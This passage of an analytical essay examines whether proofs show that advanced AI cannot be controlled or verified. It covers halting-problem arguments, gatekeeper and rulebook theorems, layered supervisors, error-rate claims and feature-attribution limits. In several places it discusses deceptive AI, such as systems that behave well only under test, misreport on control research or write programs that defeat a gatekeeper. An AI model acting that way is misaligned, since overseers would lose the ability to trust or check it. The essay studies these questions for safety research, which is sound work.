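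Nobody knows how likely it is that researchers would have found a way to control advanced AI by now if one existed. One way to estimate this probability would be to give the same researchers similar problems whose solutions someone else already knows, and count how many they solve. Without some such check, the claim that "we would have found it by now" rests on a guess.

### Multiplication and the limits people believed in

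Mathematics provides a partial check on this view, because people sometimes find out whether a long search missed something. In 2026, AI systems settled many questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The multiplication method that children learn takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, because it multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

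The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, needed only simple algebra. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method uses four small multiplications: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's uses three:

1. 1 × 3 = 3, which is the number of hundreds.
2. 2 × 4 = 8, which is the number of ones.
3. (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, and 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, which is the number of tens.

The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. For long numbers, a computer can split each number in half and repeat the trick on the halves, so the savings multiply.

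Researchers kept finding faster methods. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published one that takes about n log n steps, or roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion for numbers a million bits long. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that experts widely believed this was the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results produced by AI, including a multiplication algorithm that takes fewer than n log n steps. Harvey contrasts this result with most of the others, which he writes "were at least supposed to be true".

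The new algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε was at first 2⁻¹⁸². The difference is too small to notice on a computer, but the belief was about what is mathematically possible, so it was still false, like the earlier belief about the school method.

### Linear programming

Linear programming is the task of making a total as large or as small as possible within limits that are all simple sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with its labour and materials. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed how to solve every such problem in polynomial time, but the number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. Computer scientists wanted a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. None was known for more than forty years, until OpenAI published one on 24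 November 2026.

On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible solutions to a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the traditional simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture was that a short walk always exists, with a length at most polynomial in the shape's dimension and number of sides. Because the conjecture is false, the traditional simplex method cannot always run in polynomial time.

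Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, points out that the versions of the simplex method people use in practice do not work in that form. They alter the problem's limits slightly, among other tricks, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such alterations run in polynomial time. So one way of solving linear programs has a proven limit that the task does not have. Inferring that AI control is impossible because one approach to it failed is the same kind of step, from a method to a goal.

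Failed attempts to settle a question also give little indication of what the answer will be. Gil Kalai ran open online projects on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and on another conjecture, about families of overlapping sets called sunflowers, in 2015 and 2016. Neither project succeeded. OpenAI settled both questions in November. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* that the first conjecture is false and the second is true.

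### A hardness belief that was right

The Unique Games Conjecture is a contrasting case. It concerns puzzles, called unique games, in which each clue links two unknowns so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every clue, it is easy to find, because a guess at one unknown determines the values of those linked to it. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution satisfies almost every clue from puzzles in which no solution satisfies more than a tiny share of them.

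OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), many complexity theorists had doubted the conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do. Those limits used to depend on both the conjecture and P ≠ NP, and now depend only on P ≠ NP.

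### What a few famous cases can show

The histories of multiplication and linear programming show that experts can miss a solution for decades. Multiplication also shows that experts can wrongly agree that no solution exists. But these cases do not show how often such beliefs are wrong.

Only two of the three cases test a belief in hardness, since the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm was an open question and experts had not agreed it was impossible. One of the two beliefs was wrong and the other was right, though contested. If we had picked these two at random and had no prior opinion about how reliable such beliefs are, we could be 95% confident only that between about 9% and 91% of such beliefs are true. The two cases were actually chosen because they are famous, which makes them an even worse guide.

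Other results from 2026 are just as mixed. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that many other claims of hardness relied on the hypothesis. The hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption behind Adolfi and colleagues' result about circuits in networks with few layers. That assumption may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports it.

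A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described a simpler refutation. This suggests that the search since 1999 had missed something within people's reach, though an answer is easier to find once somebody has shown that it exists. The new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial time, so it does not refute P ≠ NP. It also has no practical use, because Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The refutation therefore gives no reason to withdraw a claim that nobody can solve large, difficult 3-SAT problems *in practice*.

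Experts can also wrongly believe that something is possible. Many believed that computers could multiply two n × n matrices in only slightly more than n² steps. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's proof that the true exponent is 9/4. Researchers had failed to reach an exponent of 2 for more than fifty years, and those failures were evidence that it was impossible.

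Some beliefs about hardness also have more support than others. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints the computer scientist Bill Gasarch's reasons for believing that certain problems are hard, which he wrote two years earlier and now calls dated. His first reason for believing P ≠ NP was the long failed search, which "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He found it more convincing that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would provide one for every problem in NP. He had no comparable reason to believe that the known methods for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, were close to the best possible. That belief rested on failed attempts and his own opinion. Claims that AI is uncontrollable have similarly limited support if they rest only on failed attempts.

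### Stronger searchers

Harvey writes that an automated system can now solve hard problems in mathematical research "far better than any human". The less capable the searchers, the less their failure supports a claim of impossibility. When better searchers quickly find what earlier ones missed, we learn that the earlier search had a lower chance of success than people thought. Some of the questions answered in the October release had been open for decades, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results took an average of three hours of ordinary computing each.

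Failed attempts by more capable searchers should eventually be stronger evidence of impossibility, but how strong depends on how often those searchers succeed. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and obtained results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions, or about 6% of the list. If the model had the same 6% chance of finding a solution that exists, its failure would raise the probability of impossibility from 50% to only about 52%. With the 45% success rate from an earlier set of problems, a failure would raise it to about 65%.

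These numbers do not transfer directly to AI control. Mathematicians can state exactly what would count as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but researchers do not agree on what would count as controlling a superintelligence, and even a stronger searcher needs to know what to look for. In AI control, the searcher might also be one of the systems that people want to control. If a deceptive model reported that it had found no way to control systems like itself, its report would be weak evidence that there was none.

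### Severe tests

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposed that researchers treat safety claims as "conjectures that must survive severe tests". The idea comes from the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. A severe test of a claim would probably expose it as false if it were false. For the claim that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon, a month of attacks by skilled people who are paid for every success comes much closer to a severe test than a thousand ordinary questions do.

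Navaie would require at least one independent and hostile attempt to overturn any major safety claim. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is too small to describe the whole field, but the result suggests such checks are uncommon. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because people can give it unlimited kinds of input. Navaie aims to make claims easier to check, not to certify systems.

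Navaie does not extend the standard to claims of impossibility, but there is good reason to, because "no input makes this chatbot dangerous" and "no method makes such systems controllable" have the same form. One counterexample would refute either claim, and a failed search supports either only to the extent that the search was likely to find a counterexample if one existed. A severe test here is a search with a high value of s. If the lack of a successful attack so far is not enough to show that a chatbot is safe, the lack of a successful control method so far is not enough to show that control is impossible.

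The standard is harder to meet for claims of impossibility. People who attack a chatbot can test it directly, but to test the claim that control is impossible, researchers would have to try methods that nobody has invented on systems that nobody has built. Those who rely on experience can instead make a narrower claim, such as that no current monitoring method reliably catches a particular kind of deception in current models. Other teams can test that claim severely by competing to build a monitor that does. With a mathematical proof, people can check the steps instead of searching for counterexamples. But the premise that the proof applies to real systems may still need a severe test, which would mean looking for systems that violate its assumptions.

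The consequences of error differ as well. Navaie wants safety claims to require stronger evidence when more harm would follow from their being false. A false claim of safety could lead a company to release a catastrophic system, while a false claim of impossibility could lead researchers to abandon a method of control that would have worked, or governments to ban systems that people could have made safe. Governments do not need to establish impossibility before they act with caution. Even a 10% chance that nobody can control a superintelligence might be reason enough not to build one, but it would not justify saying that control is impossible.

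## Whether proofs about all programs apply to trained systems

The four views first differ on oversight. If a conflict between requirements is enough to justify a claim of impossibility, people can prove that complete oversight is impossible before they study the systems they want to oversee. If such claims depend on knowing what things essentially are, people have to study the systems first. Theorems about all computer programs are a good test. Every AI system runs as a program, so these theorems may seem to apply to AI whatever else is true of it.

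### From the halting problem to harm

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable starts by numbering all programs and supposing that some procedure D can always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program G that takes a number n and uses D to check whether program n stops on input n. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. Since G is also a program, it has a number, and when its input is that number, G stops exactly if D outputs that it won't. So D is wrong about G, which contradicts the supposition.

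Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to behaviour in general. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can tell for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. A program T might search for the solution to a puzzle and stop if it finds one. A longer program could run T in isolation and then do something harmful if T stops, so it would do harm exactly if the puzzle has a solution. The same construction works for any program T, so a perfect harm checker could always tell whether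 T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. The theorem rules out a strategy that blocks every harmful action without blocking any harmless ones. A strategy that blocks every action would prevent all harm but not meet this definition.

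Later papers often omit this condition. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider treats the theorem as proof that the containment problem is unsolvable, but would accept safeguards with a small error rate. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that undecidability implies "the inevitability of misalignment" in sufficiently general systems. Undecidability alone does not support that conclusion, since a class can have many safe members even if no verifier can correctly classify all of them.

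Applying the proof to a particular superintelligence also requires the premise that the system would carry out a harmful action when a calculation inside it ends. Whether it would depends on the system, and the theorem doesn't settle it. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input, and that its instructions include at least one harmful action. But a system can run any program without taking the actions that program would take. A laptop, for example, can run any calculation and still be set up never to delete a file without a password.

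### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

A more recent paper, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), examines in detail what these proofs rule out. Tomás Pérez-Acle of San Sebastián University in Chile imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read all the code and has unlimited time. Unlike the tester who saw only a hundred answers, the gatekeeper isn't limited by missing information.

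Pérez-Acle considers three rules. A prohibition requires that the program never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Confidentiality requires that it publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Response requires that it eventually answer every request.

The gatekeeper wants one rulebook that covers exactly the programs that keep a rule and another that covers exactly those that break it. Every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that such a rulebook exists for a set of programs if and only if the set is *confirmable*, which means that some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The set of programs that stop is confirmable, since a procedure can run each program and output yes when it stops. If the set of programs that never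 stop were also confirmable, running the two procedures side by side would solve the halting problem, so that set is not confirmable.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

If a program is prohibited from opening a safe, the number of the step at which it opens the safe is evidence of a violation. Compliance is harder to confirm. Suppose a program searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds one. That program is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A procedure that could confirm that every harmless program is harmless could therefore also confirm that every endless search never ends, and no procedure can do that.

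Compliance with confidentiality can't always be confirmed either, for the same reason, since a program might publish its secret after finding a solution. Evidence also can't confirm every leak. Suppose a program publishes a 0 at once if its secret is 0, but if its secret is 1, it first searches for a solution and publishes a 0 only when it finds one. The two reports differ, and so reveal the secret, only if the search never ends, and an observer can't distinguish a report that will stay empty from one that is late. Many leaks are still easy to confirm, for example when the two reports start with different words.

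A program is responsive if it answers every request. Suppose a program handles request number n by spending n steps searching for a solution to some problem, then runs forever if it finds one and answers the request if it doesn't. This program is responsive if and only if the problem has no solution, so evidence can't confirm responsiveness in every program that has it. Evidence can't confirm unresponsiveness in every case either, because another program might answer only after finding a solution, which makes it unresponsive if and only if there is none.

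Pérez-Acle also proves a general result about rules that concern only visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm compliance with such a rule if and only if a finite record of events always settles compliance, whatever the program does later. "Never open the safe" fails this test because the program might open it at the next step, while "Publish a signed statement before doing anything else" passes. People who write rules for AI agents can use this result because they can sometimes replace a rule of the first kind with one of the second.

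One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below a million, opened it at step 1,001. Nobody can certify the Goldbach program as harmless today, but a proof of the conjecture would be enough to do so. The theorem does not make any particular program permanently impossible to certify.

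Every reliable rulebook misses some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. It searches for evidence by which the rulebook would certify the program itself, and opens the safe if it finds any. A reliable rulebook can't contain such evidence, because the program would then open the safe despite being certified. So the search never ends, and the program is harmless but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and none certified the program written for it.

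### What a time limit changes

Real programs usually run under a time limit. If the limit is T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no damage) and see whether it tries to open the safe. This always gives the right answer about those T steps. A gatekeeper who wants a faster answer might try reading the code instead.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can be much faster than the sandbox and still be right about every program. For any gatekeeper, someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's procedure on its own code. The program opens the safe if the verdict is "permit" and does nothing if it is "refuse", so any verdict reached with time to spare is wrong.

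In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full number of steps was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit. They included one that ran programs for half the steps and one that scanned the code for the forbidden instruction.

The result matters for finite machines because they have a natural time limit. A program with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So a checker can always determine whether the program is harmless, but for some programs this takes on the order of 2ᵐ steps. With 100 bits of memory, far less than any phone has, that is about 10³⁰ steps. A checker that is right about every such program must also have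 at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

### How random programs behave

These proofs rely on programs designed to defeat the checker. To find out how often ordinary programs also defeat a checker, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple simulated computer with three memory cells. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted those that hadn't performed the forbidden action by then. Pérez-Acle compared the test's verdicts with the true answers, leaving out programs whose true answer was unknown.

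Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. At 64 steps, the test missed two programs across all eleven program lengths, and at 128 or more it missed none. No fixed number of steps would be enough for every program, since longer programs can wait longer before they act, but random programs rarely wait long. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

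Even the longest confidentiality test, of 4,096 steps, wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

Random programs are a poor model of trained ones, as Pérez-Acle accepts, because nobody has trained the random programs or discarded those that failed a test. If a company repeatedly tests a model for a fixed time and retrains it whenever it misbehaves, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind the tests don't reach. Trained systems could therefore be worse than random programs in this respect, even if nobody designed them to deceive.

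### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper doesn't always have to admit every harmless program. Let P be the set of programs that keep the rule, and let O be those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper then needs a set A of programs to admit such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A includes everything in O and nothing that breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who must always reach a verdict can do this exactly if some decidable set A fits between O and P. A gatekeeper who may leave programs waiting forever needs only a confirmable one.

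Suppose the gatekeeper is only required to admit two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. Anyone can recognise these programs by reading them, and all of them are harmless, so a perfect gatekeeper is easy to build. If O is the same as P, the gatekeeper must admit every harmless program, and the impossibility returns. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires this.

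Engineers already build gatekeepers of the easier kind. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, so it also rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured a similar loss on complete collections of tiny machines, using a crude rule that admits only machines with no forbidden instruction anywhere. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on what people need the programs for.

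### Trained networks are finite

All the unconditional impossibility results so far assume that the class contains every program and that programs may run for an unlimited time. An ordinary trained network, however, is a single program that performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on an input of limited size and then stops. The proofs show that every checker is wrong about some program, but that program may be nothing like the network a company wants to check.

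People can settle a large finite part of an undecidable question, although the general question remains undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very simple idealised computers with five working states. In 2016 nobody had proved whether about 40 of these machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for all of the nearly 17 trillion machines of this size, with a computer-checked proof.

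Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and they recommend building systems that people can verify. Developers would start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

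Suppose there is a correct "judge", a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. If a network always stops and its input has L bits, someone can check it by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and applying the judge to each output. For a network that takes 20 yes-or-no answers, this means about a million runs. For a chatbot, it is infeasible, because prompts of just 100 characters drawn from 64 symbols already number about 10¹⁸⁰. Melo and colleagues therefore also suggest using the judge as a filter that replaces any rejected output with a harmless default answer. The combined system is then aligned by construction, though sometimes less useful. Both methods depend on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty.

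In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model keeps producing text until it produces a special end marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers therefore cap the length of the output. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop, so the loop needs a cap too. With both caps, the whole system always stops. Melo and colleagues stress that this makes the system's alignment possible to check in principle but does not make the system aligned.

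Even if every program in a class halts on every input, there may be no procedure that decides which of them have a given property. Pérez-Acle describes programs that take a number n, search for a solution to a puzzle for n steps, and output 1 if they find one and 0 if they don't. Every such program halts on every input. But it always outputs 0 exactly when its puzzle has no solution, and no procedure can decide that for every puzzle. Melo and colleagues can check every case only because their networks also have inputs of limited size, though their paper's title attributes this to halting.

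The theorems apply more directly to the code an AI system writes than to the network that writes it. An agent that submits Python programs can submit anything Python can express, and if it is trying to get past the gatekeeper, it may submit exactly the kind of program the proofs describe.

### Systems that keep changing

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita's main argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026) is that a company can check a fixed system, at least in principle, but the resulting certificate may provide no assurance once the system modifies itself.

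In a direct reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita agrees that people can check any one finite system by exhaustive search. But a system that modifies itself may end up in some other configuration, and no procedure can decide, for every safety requirement, whether the requirement holds in *all* finite configurations. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. However, the theorem covers configurations of every size, and a system that runs in one data centre can't outgrow it. With an upper limit on size, there are only finitely many configurations, so the question is decidable, although checking them all would take far too long.

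Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to programs that change. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its next version. If Φ depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written, then whether Φ preserves the program's safety status also depends only on what the program does. If Φ preserves that status for some programs but not others, no procedure can tell for every program whether the next version will be as safe as the current one.

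From this Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That doesn't follow, because a rule that endangers some programs may be harmless to others. Here is a small counterexample. Suppose a system is an endless list of answers, and it is safe if every answer is 1 or 2. The update rule looks at the first answer. If it is 1, the rule inserts a 2 right after it and moves the rest along. If it is 2, the rule replaces the next answer with a forbidden 3. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no procedure can predict its effect on every system. But consider the system that starts as

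1, 1, 1, 1, …

The sequence becomes 1, 2, 1, 1, …, then 1, 2, 2, 1, …, and so on. It changes at every update, but anyone can prove that it will never contain a 3.

A weaker conclusion still holds. If nobody knows anything about how a system will modify itself, no general method can extend today's certificate to tomorrow's version. Someone has to check each version, and if a new version starts work before the check is finished, it runs uncertified until then. Developers can avoid this by making the system wait, or by allowing only changes that they have proved harmless. Gumbau Mezquita mentions both options and their drawbacks, which are delay and a less flexible system.

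### Supervisors above supervisors

Many researchers hope to have AI systems supervise other AI systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to a regress. A supervisor much weaker than the system it watches can inspect only part of what that system does, so the system could misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to represent everything the system might do would be just as general, and so just as hard to certify. It would need its own supervisor, which would need another, and the top one would remain uncertified however many were added.

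The proof assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself. But a company can freeze a supervisor's parameters, which makes it a fixed finite system that people can study for as long as they like. A supervisor can also be much weaker than the system it supervises if the stronger system has to supply evidence. For example, the proof checker Lean can check OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, though it could never have found that proof. Similarly, a weak gatekeeper could require a proof of safety for every action and block any action without one. It would block some safe actions, as the Linux verifier does, and it would need an exact definition of a safe action, which is easier to give for a file system than for medical advice.

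The regress argument shows that adding supervisors can't produce certainty by itself. People who trust the top supervisor must have some other reason, such as a proof about a simple design or a long record of severe tests. The same is true of human institutions such as court systems, where nobody supervises the highest court.

### Allowing a small error rate

All these theorems are about checkers or systems that never make a mistake. Most engineers would accept a very small error rate, but Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that the impossibility holds even if such errors are allowed.

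Yao's proof about verification starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and constructs a system that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. Verifying that the system is perfectly safe therefore means verifying that the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. This problem is coNP-complete, so it has no efficient general method if P ≠ NP. Yao then allows an error rate, but requires it to be below 2⁻ᵐ. A single unsafe input already produces an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so this tolerance permits no errors, and the result is the same as the theorem about perfect safety.

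At a tolerance of one error in a billion, the proof covers only systems with at most 29 input bits, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as m grows and falls below one in a billion at m = 30. A computer can try all 537 million inputs of a 29-bit system. The proof therefore supports nearly the opposite of Yao's further claim that a realistic tolerance, such as one error in a billion, lies inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

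Random testing becomes useful when the tolerance is larger than 2⁻ᵐ. If more than 1% of a system's inputs led to unsafe behaviour, 300 random tests would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such input, however large the system is. A tolerance of one in a billion requires about three billion tests for the same chance. Yao calculates that an AI system with that error rate, making a thousand decisions a second, would fail every 11.6 days. At the same speed, it could complete three billion tests in about 35 days. Few people need to know the exact error rate, which may still be intractable to compute.

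Yao offers a general "inheritance" theorem to extend other impossibility results to non-zero error rates. It starts from the claim that perfectly safe systems take up no volume in the space of all parameter settings, as a line takes up no area on a page. Yao infers that systems with a small error rate take up no volume either. The proof wrongly treats the systems with at most 1% errors as a subset of those with, say, at most 0.1% errors, when allowing more errors adds systems to the set. Suppose a system has one parameter between 0 and 1 and its error rate equals that parameter. Only the setting 0 is perfectly safe, but one setting in a hundred has an error rate of at most 1%. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems had a hazard probability below 1%, but a random search should have found none if such systems took up no volume.

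### When the worst case matters

Yao has a better argument for taking worst cases seriously. Computer scientists are willing to use methods with a terrible worst case if that case almost never comes up. But a capable AI system with the wrong goal would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so those situations would come up much more often than they would by chance. A deceptive system might also behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

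This weakens the case for random testing, which assumes that the tests resemble later use. Three billion successful tests are little evidence of safety if the system can recognise a test, or if users spend months looking for a prompt that makes it fail. Pérez-Acle's simulations have the same limitation, because the random programs were not adversarial. The typical case is the better guide unless something is selecting for failure, such as an attacker, the system itself or a training process that removes only the failures people can see, in which case the worst case is.

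But even a determined adversary doesn't restore the original impossibility. The adversarial programs in the proofs defeat a gatekeeper who must be right about every program. A gatekeeper who may refuse anything suspicious is much less vulnerable to them. A filter on the system's actions can also block a forbidden action when the system attempts it, without predicting it. Filters work only for actions that people can specify in advance and recognise in time.

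### What people need to know about the system

Pérez-Acle suggests asking three questions when applying the theorems: whether the agent can submit any program, with no limit on running time; whether the rule is about what programs do, not how they are written; and whether every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check. If all three answers are yes, no pair of rulebooks can be complete. Applying the admission theorem also requires asking whether the gatekeeper has to admit everything harmless.

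The applicability premise depends on ordinary facts about a system and how people use it, not on what AI systems essentially are. For example, an engineer can add a time limit in an afternoon, and it can later be removed. Two copies of the same network can also differ in whether the theorem applies, because one answers single questions and the other writes and runs its own code. The proofs themselves need no facts about AI, as people who rely on conflicts between requirements would expect.

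One could reply that generality is essential to AGI. Gumbau Mezquita comes close to this by defining AGI as able to compute anything computable and to modify itself without limit. The theorems then apply to every AGI by definition, but people still have to find out whether any real system fits the definition and whether they need one that does. Alfonseca and colleagues think they do, because they believe restricted programs can't help with problems as hard as epidemics, poverty and climate change. This claim about usefulness looks doubtful for the restriction that matters most here, a limit on the number of steps. A system that had to stop after 10³⁰ steps could still work on a vaccine for longer than any laboratory would wait.

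With a limit like that, the halting problem no longer rules out checking, but a check can still take too long to be practical. Worst-case proofs establish how long checking takes only for a checker that must handle every system in the class. A claim that nobody can check a particular kind of trained network in practice therefore needs evidence about those networks, such as whether training gives them a structure that makes checking easier.

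## Whether limits on interpretability can be proved without looking inside

Several researchers have proved limits on interpretability without studying trained networks. Their argument is that if two networks differ in some property but produce identical measurements, a method that relies only on those measurements cannot tell which network has the property. Similarly, a kitchen scale cannot distinguish a kilogram of salt from a kilogram of sugar. We can know this without any chemistry, as long as we know that two such bags exist and weigh the same.

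### The argument from indistinguishability

Let C be a class of systems, let P be a property, and let e(x) be the evidence that some method collects about system x. Suppose C contains two systems x and y such that

e(x) = e(y), but x has P and y does not.

Then no rule that uses only this evidence is right about every member of C. The two systems that gave a tester the same hundred answers were such a pair. The argument uses no facts about how x and y work.

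A similar limit holds when x and y are nearly indistinguishable to the tester. Suppose that, for any set of possible observations, the probability of producing one of them differs by at most d between x and y. Then the tester's error probabilities on x and y add up to at least 1 − d. If d is 0.1, the tester is wrong about one of the systems at least 45% of the time.

Anyone who uses this argument still has to show that the class contains two networks that differ in the property in question but for which the method gives the same result. Counting alone can't show this. Any method that reduces a large network to a few numbers will give some different networks the same numbers, but those networks might differ only in ways that don't affect the property.

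The argument also fails if the evidence includes a network's full design and all its parameters, because two networks that share these respond identically to every input. Proofs of this kind therefore apply only to methods that use only part of this information. People who have all the parameters may still fail to understand them, but for other reasons, such as the hardness of finding circuits.

### Scores for features

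Suppose a bank's network turns facts about an applicant, called features, into a score. A *feature attribution* method gives each feature a number that is meant to show how much it contributed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove a limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the numbers for an applicant x add up to

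f(x) − average of f over the baseline,

where f is the model and the baseline is a set of comparison cases. It is *linear* if, whenever a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

A model with one feature, income, is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be a single applicant with income 0, and let the real applicant have income 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Compare two models:

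- Model A gives the score t to an applicant with income t.
- Model B gives the score 4t up to an income of ½, and 3 − 2t above that.

Both models give a score of 0 at income 0 and a score of 1 at income 1, so income gets an attribution of 1 in both. But a small raise would increase the applicant's score under A and reduce it under B, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution which effect a raise would have.

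Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the class has both. So for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, no test based on the attribution alone has better worst-case error rates than guessing. An attribution of zero is no more informative, although the paper describes how researchers studying clinical trials took attributions near zero to mean that eligibility rules had no effect on survival.

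The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class contains models that combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. The design of ReLU networks shows that they can represent such models, so there is no need to examine a trained one.

Training may not produce every model a design can represent, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could be used to determine if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

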